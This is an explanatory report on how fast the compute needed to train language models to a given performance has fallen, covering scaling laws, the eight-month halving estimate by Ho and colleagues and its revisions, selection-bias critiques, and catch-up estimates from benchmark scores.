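# How fast language-model training has become more efficient, and whether the gains will last

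## What algorithmic efficiency means and how it is expressed

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Training one takes enormous amounts of text and computation. Models have improved since the early 2010s partly because developers use more computation to train each one, and partly because they have found ways to get more out of the computation they use. Algorithmic efficiency measures the second effect by how little computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. OpenAI's 2020 post *AI and efficiency* compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a given amount of computation could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

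Many papers call growth in this efficiency "algorithmic progress". Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI prefers "software progress" in his newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), because much of the gain may come from better training data. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Other estimates of the halving time are much shorter or much longer.

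### Compute, loss and the scaling law

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and text enters it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted roughly two operations per parameter for each token that passes through the network, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much as that first pass, which brings the total to six. Training compute is therefore

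C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Research on algorithmic efficiency usually measures a model's performance by its loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over a test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, would be 8. A lower loss is better. The loss depends on the test text and on how it is split into tokens, so two losses are comparable only when both match.

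In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text. Until recently, this stage took most of the compute. Post-training is what developers do to the model afterwards, such as training it further on examples of instructions and answers. A small amount of post-training can greatly improve performance on some tasks. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks (standard tests), with about 0.1% extra training compute. Most efficiency estimates still describe pre-training, because developers publish little about how much compute post-training uses.

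Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula, a scaling law, to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They recovered most of the data points from a published chart and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

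With those constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, of which the size penalty and the data penalty each make up about 0.08. An older model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using nearly the same compute. Its size penalty is smaller, at 0.05, but its data penalty is 0.13, so its predicted loss is 2.00. Chinchilla's improvement came from dividing the compute budget differently between parameters and text. In this literature, "algorithm" includes rules of thumb for dividing that budget as well as new network designs.

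When a developer divides each compute budget optimally, the part of the loss above E falls as a power of compute. The scaling exponent is αβ/(α + β), about 0.18 here, so ten times the compute removes about a third of that part of the loss. Improving a model only by spending more on compute is therefore slow and expensive, so a method that cuts the compute needed several-fold is valuable.

Two network designs recur in the evidence. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard for language before 2017, processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, which replaced it, relates each token directly to all earlier ones and can process a whole passage in parallel during training.

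### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose an old method needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 2.5 × 10^20. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because the old one needs four times the compute to match it.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) express the gain from an improvement as a ratio of training compute, C′/C. C is the compute used to train a model with the improvement, and C′ is the compute needed to reach the same performance without it. C′ is difficult to find because it often requires a training run that nobody has done. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results, so they could often give only a lower bound. For example, if an improved small model beats an unimproved one trained with twenty times the compute, the gain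 is more than 20. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help across domains, while many improvements help in only one.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A developer who spends 10^21 FLOP on the new method in the example has an effective compute of 4 × 10^21 FLOP, the amount the old method would have needed to do as well. If the developer also triples the physical compute, effective compute rises to 12 × 10^21 FLOP. Effective compute is always relative to an older method, called the reference algorithm.

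The effective-compute figure is correct only if the factor of 4, measured at one level of loss, also holds at a lower loss and a larger budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A single multiplier is f(C) at one level of compute.

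### Halving times and yearly factors

Some sources report how fast efficiency grows as a halving time and others as a factor per year. If the compute needed for fixed performance halves every h months, efficiency grows by a factor of

2^(12/h)

each year. In the other direction, a yearly factor g corresponds to a halving time of 12/log₂(g) months. A doubling time for efficiency or for effective compute at a constant physical budget is the same quantity under another name.

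| Halving time | Factor per year | Compute still needed after one year | Factor over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.6 | 63% | 4 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 35% | 23 |
| 4 months | 8 | 12.5% | 512 |
| 2 months | 64 | 1.6% | about 262,000 |

An efficiency gain of a factor of 3 a year is equivalent to a halving time of 7.6 months, and a factor of 10 to 3.6 months. Halving times can make a disagreement between estimates look smaller than it is. Over three years, a halving time of four months produces more than twenty times the gain of a halving time of eight months.

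### A direct measurement: image recognition, 2012 to 2019

The cleanest way to measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency is to train the old and new systems to the same level of performance and count the operations each needs. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, before anyone had a comparable series of measurements for language models. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each had used when it reached AlexNet's accuracy.

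EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It took 22 times fewer passes over the images, and each pass took half the arithmetic. Over the whole period, the compute requirement halved about every 16 months, a factor of 1.7 a year. Moore's law, the long-run trend in the cost of hardware, would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same years. For the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network, the halving time was almost the same, at 17 months. Progress was faster in machine translation, where a Transformer outperformed a system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute.

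Even a direct count is imprecise. AlexNet reached almost all of its final accuracy in the first 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Changing how the learning rate declined over a run often moved a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown suspected that the true gain was higher than their figure, because their series starts from AlexNet and so leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself had saved over scaling up its predecessors, which nobody could observe.

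They also made an early estimate of growth in effective compute. The compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and image classifiers had become 25 times more efficient. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They described this estimate as more speculative than the rest of the paper, since it applies an efficiency figure from image recognition to game-playing and language systems.

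### Efficiency as what is left over

Such retraining is mostly too expensive for large language models, so researchers usually infer efficiency instead. They collect the compute, performance and release dates of past models and estimate how much performance improves with additional compute. After allowing for the difference in compute between older and newer models, they credit the remaining improvement to algorithms. Katja Grace took the same approach in her 2013 study of chess and Go programs, which Hernandez and Brown discuss. She estimated how many rating points a doubling of hardware adds, and attributed to software all the improvement that Moore's law does not explain.

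Economists measure productivity this way. Total factor productivity is the growth in output left after accounting for growth in labour and capital. RAND, a policy research organisation, reports that economists generally regard it as the best proxy for pure technological progress. However, *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025), a paper on how to account for AI in economic statistics, describes it as a black box because a residual does not show what produced it.

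The same complaint applies here, because the leftover includes both better network designs and anything else that improved over the same years and that the analyst did not measure. Better data is the most important candidate. Developers now carefully filter and rewrite their training text, and in a table of compute and scores, a model that reaches the same score on less but cleaner text looks the same as one with a better algorithm. Epoch AI accepts this, and its page *AI software progress* counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. The leftover also includes skill at particular tests where developers have chosen their data with those tests in mind.

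Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes efficiency gains even harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the capability of the original BERT model and used 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of about thirtyfold if the compute used to train BERT is left out. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and distillation alone does not let a developer surpass the best model already trained.

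Errors in estimating the contribution of compute have the same effect. If analysts underestimate how much extra compute improves a model, they attribute the difference to algorithms. Newer models are generally also larger, so the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate.

### Two pictures of an improvement

On a chart of performance against the logarithm of training compute, each method traces a rising line. Equal horizontal distances represent equal multiples of compute, so the horizontal gap between two lines is the compute-equivalent gain.

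In the simpler picture, a new method shifts the whole line to the left without changing its slope. Such a gain is scale-invariant, so a method that gives a student with one graphics card a gain of 4 gives the largest laboratory the same gain. Early evidence favoured this view. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that better designs and training procedures lowered a model's error without changing how steeply it fell. However, they plotted error against the amount of training data, and large Transformers were not yet available to test.

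The new line may instead be steeper, in which case the gap widens as compute increases and the gain is scale-dependent. If the avoidable loss falls as C^−p under the old method and as C^−q under the new one, the gain grows as C^(q/p − 1), which is constant only when p and q are equal. Suppose p = 0.15 and q = 0.18, and the gain is 4 at 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, as in the earlier example. The gain is then 10 with a hundred times more compute and 1.6 with a hundred times less. Below about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, the new method is worse than the old one. Gundlach and colleagues report such a difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers.

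A measured trend means different things under the two pictures. Under a parallel shift, rising efficiency implies that researchers keep finding improvements. Under a change of slope, developers could adopt one new method, find nothing further, and still record rising efficiency against the old method for as long as they kept increasing compute. Assessing the trend therefore requires knowing both how large the past gains were, at a stated level of compute and against a stated older method, and whether further gains come from new ideas, better data, or more compute spent on existing ideas.

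## Statistical estimates from published model results

Researchers who publish a new language model usually report its perplexity on a few standard texts, some of which have been in use for more than a decade. Together, the papers record how performance, model size and training data have changed. Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to these results, adding terms that let a model of fixed size improve with the calendar year. They derived their halving time of about eight months from those terms. The estimate is very sensitive to the small fitted exponent for training data, which is the subject of the main criticism of the study.

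### The models and the formula

Ho and colleagues used results on Penn Treebank, which consists largely of newspaper articles, and on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which come from Wikipedia. They gathered about 410 models from 226 papers and ran the tests themselves for 25 models. About 231 models from 2012 to 2023 had the data they needed, which were perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training set size. Of these, 103 were Transformers, and most of the rest were LSTMs and other recurrent networks. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled and compressed models, along with models that look up text in a separate store, because they expected these to scale differently. In the main fit they also kept at most three models per paper, since many similar models from one paper would make the result look more certain than it is.

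Their formula starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Let t be the number of years since a reference date. A model with N parameters and D training tokens is assumed to perform like a reference-date model with

N_eff = N × e^(g_N t) parameters and D_eff = D × e^(g_D t) tokens,

where g_N and g_D are constant yearly growth rates. Putting these into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt),

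with a = α × g_N and b = β × g_D. The constants a and b are the rates at which the two penalties shrink each year when model size and training data stay the same. In most versions of the fit, Ho and colleagues set E, the loss of a perfect model, to zero, because their data were too noisy to estimate it. The formula also builds in a parallel shift: a year of progress multiplies effective parameters and effective data by the same factors at every scale.

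### From fitted constants to a halving time

Effective parameters double when e^(g_N T) = 2, which happens after T = ln 2 / g_N years. Since g_N = a/α, the doubling time for effective parameters is

T_N = (α/a) × ln 2,

and the same steps give the doubling time for effective data,

T_D = (β/b) × ln 2.

Training compute is 6ND, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, and it grows at the rate g_N + g_D. A doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate, so when growth rates add, the inverses of the doubling times add:

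T_C = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^−1.

T_C, the doubling time for effective compute, is the study's halving time.

The first version of the paper gives α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. With these constants, effective parameters double in almost 12 years, effective data doubles in about nine months, and T_C is 8.7 months. The published figure is 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 a year. Ho and colleagues obtained it by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the models (bootstrapping) and taking the median result.

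In this example nearly all the progress comes through the data term, but this does not establish that researchers learned to use data better and made no progress with parameters. Neither a nor b differs reliably from zero on its own. When one comes out high in a resample, the other comes out low, because the two terms can explain the same improvement over time. Only their combined effect is reasonably stable. Anson Ho writes in his later newsletter for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters. The fit also cannot separate better use of data from better data, which would require retraining experiments.

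The halving time also depends heavily on β, because a given yearly improvement is equivalent to more data when extra data seems to help less. With β = 0.040, doubling the training data shrinks the data penalty by 2.7%. A year of progress shrinks it by 3.5%, which is equivalent to about 1.3 doublings of data. If β were 0.08 and b stayed the same, a year would be equivalent to about 0.65 of a doubling.

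Ho and colleagues got an extreme result when they tried a formula that uses total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data. The fitted exponent was 0.004, and the estimated halving time was one to five months. They rejected this formula, partly because it gives the same loss for a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens as for a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. It also predicted results outside the fitted sample poorly.

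### Ninety versions of the fit

Theory does not determine the exact form of the formula. The rate of progress could differ among the three test texts, Transformers could have their own exponents, or progress could act on data alone. Ho and colleagues fitted 15 such structures, each with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that pulls the fitted constants towards zero. They compared the resulting 90 versions using leave-one-out cross-validation, which meant fitting each version to every language model except one, predicting the loss of the omitted model, and repeating this for each model.

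Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each of the three test texts, but the same exponents and rates of progress for all of them. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses. A version with separate rates of progress for each text did almost exactly as well, but it has more constants and does not give one overall rate.

Versions that assumed no progress over time did clearly worse, with an average squared error of at least 0.063, against 0.049 for the preferred version. The evidence that models improved by more than scale can explain is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of improvement.

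The comparison is less conclusive about whether new methods change the slope of the scaling law. Ho and colleagues tried a version in which all progress comes from exponents that drift with the date. It predicted about as badly as the versions with no progress, and they concluded that changing exponents had contributed little. But a smooth drift poorly describes a switch from one kind of network to another. Another version gave Transformers their own exponents. In the edition published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which corrected some of the data, that version had a best error of 0.044, against 0.047 for the preferred one. The difference is small, but it is consistent with Transformers having a different slope, in which case a single yearly rate would be the wrong summary.

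### Why the interval widened

The abstract of the first version gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. In the NeurIPS abstract, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval is normally narrower than a 95% interval from the same analysis, so the uncertainty appears to have grown a great deal. However, the two abstracts describe different quantities. The earlier interval covers the preferred version alone, and the later one pools the estimates from many versions. Put on the same footing, the figures are:

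| | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred version, median | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Preferred version, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 2.4 to 14.8 months |
| Pooled versions, median | 7.8 months | 7.5 months |
| Pooled versions, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 months | 0.9 to 24.6 months |

The results changed because Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data and pooled the estimates differently. The earlier pool held the ten best combinations of structure and regularisation, so one structure could appear several times. The later pool includes each structure once, at its best regularisation strength, which gives more weight to disagreement between structures. The headline estimate stayed at eight months because the pooled median hardly moved. The preferred version's median fell to 6.1 months, or a factor of 3.9 a year, up from 2.7 before the revisions.

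Anson Ho's newsletter for Epoch AI gives the study's result as a factor of 3 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 64. The range is converted from halving times of 2 to 22 months. The lower limit of 2 months is rounded up from 1.7, which would give a factor of about 130 a year instead of 64. Ho and colleagues doubt the very short halving times and say they report them for transparency. The newsletter also mentions a bug in the study's code, which changed the numbers very little.

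The estimate also depends on choices that the 90 versions don't vary, including how to count repeated training data. Older models often made many passes over a small training set, in a few cases hundreds. The main analysis counts each token once, however often a model saw it. When Ho and colleagues counted every pass, the median halving time fell from 6.1 to 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 22 months. About 100 models had no recorded number of passes, and assuming one pass for each gave a median of 1.7 months and an interval that included no progress. They distrust both results because repeated passes over the same text help less and less. When they discounted repeated passes and again assumed one pass where the number was missing, the median was 5.8 months, close to the main estimate.

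A simpler check, which doesn't use the scaling law, is to pick a level of performance and measure how fast the compute that later models used to reach it declined. In the first version of the paper, this compute halved every 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2, every 6.9 months at the level of Gopher and every 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, another large Transformer. On the corrected data, two such comparisons gave halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months. Each estimate rests on a handful of models, and the choice of level changes the result by more than a factor of two, so the check supports rapid progress but can't narrow the range much.

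These data provide little evidence about whether progress sped up or slowed down. Ho and colleagues split the period at each year from 2016 to 2020 and estimated separate rates before and after the split. Progress looked faster after every split, but the difference was large only for 2017 and usually marginal for the other years. They do not regard this as strong evidence of an acceleration, and they note that the test could easily miss a moderate change. They also tried to estimate the rate from networks other than Transformers, which might have shown whether progress depended on that one design, but the 95% interval in the paper's first version, −30.6 to 34.8 months, was too wide to tell.

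### Nine years of compounded progress

Ho and colleagues compounded such a rate from 2014 to 2023 and calculated that better pre-training methods had the same effect on performance as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical training compute grew roughly a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Physical compute accounted for a little under two-thirds of that growth, measured in doublings.

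The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation and is very sensitive to the rate. A steady halving time of 14 months would give a total gain of about 200-fold over nine years, while 5 months would give about 3-million-fold. Both halving times lie within the interval in the paper's first abstract.

Ho and colleagues also give reasons to distrust the figure. They found no 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, in their data, partly because observing one directly would require an early model trained with very large amounts of compute, and early researchers did not train such models. More seriously, the calculation ignores how the benefit of a method can change with scale. Some old tricks, such as particular tokenizers or training settings, may stop helping as models grow. Some recent methods may do little for small models, and at small scales an LSTM can be more efficient than a Transformer.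 They say their work does not provide compelling evidence that an extremely small model trained with every modern method could match a much larger one. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to account for the total gain with controlled experiments.

The study also divides the improvement in performance between scale and algorithms. Because the formula is nonlinear, a better algorithm reduces perplexity by a different amount before the model grows than after. Ho and colleagues therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Depending on which two models they compared, scaling up parameters and data explained 60–95% of the improvement, and algorithms explained the other 5–40%. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only about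 7% between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

The share due to algorithms can fall even if algorithms improve as fast as before. Spending on compute accelerated around 2018, so the same algorithmic progress would make up a smaller part of a larger total. Ho and colleagues prefer this explanation because their split-year test showed no slowdown after the Transformer arrived. They describe the percentages as illustrative, since they come from single best-fit values.

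To estimate the Transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added to the formula a constant that lowers a Transformer's predicted loss by a fixed percentage. The best fit was 4.6%, which they converted into a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 at a budget of 10^25 FLOP, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. On the corrected data, they put the gain at 9.6. A gain of 7.2 accounts for about a fifth of the doublings in the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of progress. This small reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute because the fitted exponents are small. The formula uses the same exponents for Transformers and older networks, so the estimated gain can grow only slightly with scale. At 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the budget, it was still 6.6.

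Their estimate for the Chinchilla rule, which divides compute between parameters and text, was less stable. It ranged from 1.75 to 4 in the first version, depending on model size, and from 1.25 to 1.6 in the NeurIPS version.

### When developers choose compute in response to quality

The preferred formula assumes that efficiency depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this cannot be literally true, because it would mean that the AI companies Anthropic and xAI and a university group all had equally good algorithms in 2025.

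Developers choose their compute budgets after seeing how well their methods work, for instance in smaller experiments. Differences between developers can therefore cause selection bias, not just noise. An analyst who cannot observe the quality of a developer's methods may attribute some of its effect to compute, or may underestimate the effect of compute.

Whitfill works through a simplified case in which the model is so large that its size penalty vanishes, and E is zero. He adds a term ε to the formula for effective data, which becomes D × e^(g_D t + ε). A positive ε means that a developer's methods are better than the average for that date. Taking logarithms of the loss gives

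ln L = ln B − β ln D − bt − βε.

The analyst knows L, D and t, but not ε. Fitting the equation without the last term gives estimates β̂ and b̂, and the estimated rate of progress is b̂/β̂. Whitfill proves that

sign(bias of b̂/β̂) = −sign(Cov(ln D, ε)).

The estimate of progress is too low if developers with better methods train on more data than others at the same date, and too high if they train on less. The proof assumes that training sets grow over time, that more data helps and that methods improve. It also requires that the covariance is not too negative compared with how much the size of training sets varies around its trend.

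Suppose the best developers also have the largest training sets. Their models do well because of both better methods and more data, but the analyst sees only the extra data and overestimates how much it helps. With β̂ too high, each year of improvement appears to be worth fewer doublings of data than it is. If the best developers instead use less data, large training sets tend to come with weaker methods, so data seems less useful than it is and β̂ is too low, which makes progress look too fast.

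The covariance could plausibly be positive or negative. A company that is good at collecting and processing data is probably good at algorithms too, which would make it positive. But a company with better algorithms may need less data to stay ahead, which would make it negative. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic can release a better model than xAI with a modest training set, and if it cares only about having the leading model, it has no reason to pay for a larger one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which studies broader capability scores, compares models within the same family to estimate the effect of compute. According to the paper, pooling all models instead makes compute look more effective and progress slower, which is the direction of error that a positive covariance would produce.

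Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the bias could be. He took the actual dates and training set sizes from the Ho study and invented losses for them, assuming a true rate of progress of 45% a year, about half of what the study found. He then varied the correlation between ε and the logarithm of training set size, running the simulation 1,000 times for each value. These rates are continuous, so the true halving time was about 18 months. At a correlation of 0.5, the fit gave a rate of 16.5% a year, or a halving time of roughly 50 months. At −0.5, it gave 93% a year, or roughly 9 months. A published halving time of eight or nine months could therefore arise even if the true one were twice as long. Whitfill cautions that the exact size of the bias depends on how much he assumed developers differ.

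### The gap between 0.04 and 0.37

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence about the direction of the actual bias. Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed cannot suffer from this selection problem. Besiroglu and colleagues' reanalysis of the experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues gives a β of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the first version of the Ho study. If the true value is nine times higher and b is correct, the study overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. The halving time would then be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for many reasons besides selection. Anson Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his newsletter for Epoch AI.

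Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Over most of that range, their fitted curve has a similar slope to those of Hoffmann and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues, although the exponents differ greatly. The data therefore cannot show which exponent is right.

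Curves with such different exponents can stay close together partly because Hoffmann's formula applies the exponent only to the part of the loss above E. Without E, the fitted terms have to cover the whole loss, most of which extra data cannot remove, so the exponent has to be smaller. A small exponent can arise even without selection. Kaplan and colleagues, whose formula also has no E, found in controlled experiments that loss falls as compute to the power of only 0.048.

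Ho and colleagues tested a version with E. Its exponents were very similar and its halving time was 8.8 months, so they put little weight on this explanation. But their estimate of E was close to zero, whereas the reanalysis of Hoffmann's experiments gives 1.82, so the test does not show what would happen with a realistic E.

The size of the error depends on the cause of the gap. If the gap comes from the missing E, b and β are both too small by roughly the same factor. The rate of progress is b/β, so the two errors largely cancel and the halving time changes little. Whitfill's ninefold correction replaces only β, so it does not account for this cancellation.

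If selection is responsible, b̂ is too high, and the overstatement would be even greater than ninefold. However, Whitfill's equations suggest that selection cannot explain the whole gap. However the fit divides the credit between data and time, it has to match the average yearly fall in log loss. If g is the yearly growth in ln D, this means that

b + βg = b̂ + β̂g.

With β = 0.37, β̂ = 0.04 and b̂ = 0.036, the true b is 0.036 − 0.33g. If training sets in the sample grew by more than about 12% a year, b is negative, meaning that methods got worse every year. The two simulation results imply that training sets grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year. This is a rough check, because the fitted constants come from a formula that also has a size penalty. Even so, something other than selection probably accounts for much of the gap. The ninefold figure shows how much could depend on β, but is not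 a good estimate of the study's error.

### What more data would fix

Some of the study's uncertainty is sampling noise, since only 231 models were usable. Their developers also did not all run the tests in the same way. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Undoing some artefacts in how WikiText-103 splits words lowered it by about as much in one case, and switching an LSTM to smaller word fragments lowered it by about 30%. Adding more models would average out random differences in testing and narrow the interval, but it would not remove the error if developers have gradually moved to more favourable ways of testing. Ho and colleagues think changes in testing are too small to explain the whole trend.

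The correlation between compute and time is harder to deal with. If every developer exactly tripled its compute every year, we couldn't tell from any number of models whether better performance came from the compute or from the passage of time. Real budgets vary, so the estimate relies on exceptions to the trend, such as small recent models. More models that follow the trend would narrow the interval only slowly. Large models built with old methods would be much more informative, but developers have little reason to train them.

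Gundlach and colleagues argue that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress. If they are right, estimates that assume a fixed yearly gain use the wrong formula, and a larger sample would make them more precise without making them correct.

More data would not remove selection bias either. Whitfill's result applies to very large samples, where random errors have averaged out but the bias remains. With more published results, the interval would shrink around the wrong value. He suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Another option is to find something that changes how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their methods. An unexpected delay in chip deliveries that affected only some developers might qualify. Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost every attempt to infer algorithmic progress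 from observational data, whatever the measure of performance.

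## Estimates from capability scores, prices and insiders

Perplexity is a poor measure of the abilities people now want from language models, such as solving problems or writing software. The eight-month estimate also stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training. To get a more current rate, researchers have used benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training, and the prices companies charge for models that reach a given score. Their central estimates range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 a year.

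### The least compute that reaches a given score

The simplest method is the one that Ho and colleagues used to check their perplexity results. An analyst picks a score, orders the models that reach it by release date, and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier one. The analyst then plots the logarithm of their compute against release date and fits a straight line. If compute falls tenfold a year along that line, efficiency is growing tenfold a year.

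Aaron Scher used this method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.) Two of Alibaba's Qwen models make a short example. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and saw 18 trillion tokens in training, which comes to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP with 10% added for post-training. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did better on benchmarks after only 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training. That is an 11-fold reduction, and at the same pace the reduction over a full year would be

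11^(12/7.5) ≈ 46,

a halving time of a little over two months. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it generated about seven times as many tokens in working through the same set of benchmarks. Some of the compute that Alibaba saved in training is spent again whenever someone uses the model.

For the full analysis, Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. He fitted a separate line at each of twelve score levels. The slowest rate of efficiency gain was a factor of 2 a year, from a line through just two models, and the fastest was a factor of 30,000. The median was 16.

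Scher also averaged the slopes using weights that he describes as subjective. He gave the most weight to levels where many models had set a new low in compute. He gave less to the two lowest levels, because the data contain few early, weak models, and none to levels of 50 and above. The weighted average was 1.76 powers of ten a year, or a factor of 57 a year, which he rounds to 60. Without the level that had the 30,000-fold rate, the same weights would give a factor of about 25.

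One critic objected that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The critic argued that their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any ordinary model that later matched them looked like a big advance. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted figure fell from 57 to 44. The critic accepted that the claim was wrong, but said that the weighted figure had still dropped a lot, probably because of Grok 3 alone.

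The critic had other reasons for thinking the rate was too high. Developers of newer models may tune them more closely to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. Even so, the two made similar forecasts. For the year to September 2026, Scher expected the compute needed to match the model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to fall 20-fold, and the critic expected it to fall roughly 13-fold. Scher's 80% interval for the yearly rate is 2-fold to 200-fold.

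### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher measured what he calls "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the compute needed for an existing capability falls. This rate helps predict how soon a small company could reproduce today's best model. Predicting how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing requires the rate of frontier progress, meaning the amount by which better methods improve the best models on a given compute budget. The frontier rate is harder to measure because it depends on how well older methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave them.

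Catching up might be faster because a follower can train on the leading model's outputs and knows that the target is achievable, and the leader's methods may have become public. The first model to reach a score may also have used much more compute than it needed. In Scher's data, Grok 3 was the first model to pass a score of 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with far less compute. The difference did not come from a tenfold improvement discovered in that week. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to an implausible 5^12, or more than 200 million, over a year.

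Missing data makes this problem worse. Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1 because there is no reliable estimate of its compute. o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier, and plausibly with less compute, so including it could have made the line less steep.

Frontier progress isn't necessarily slower, however. If extra compute improves the best models only slightly, matching the gain from a better method could take a very large multiple of compute. Scher's lines can't show whether this is true, because they compare only models that developers trained.

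### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. At first nearly every model fails, and before long nearly every model scores close to 100%. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and three colleagues get around this by combining 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has a single capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

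score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

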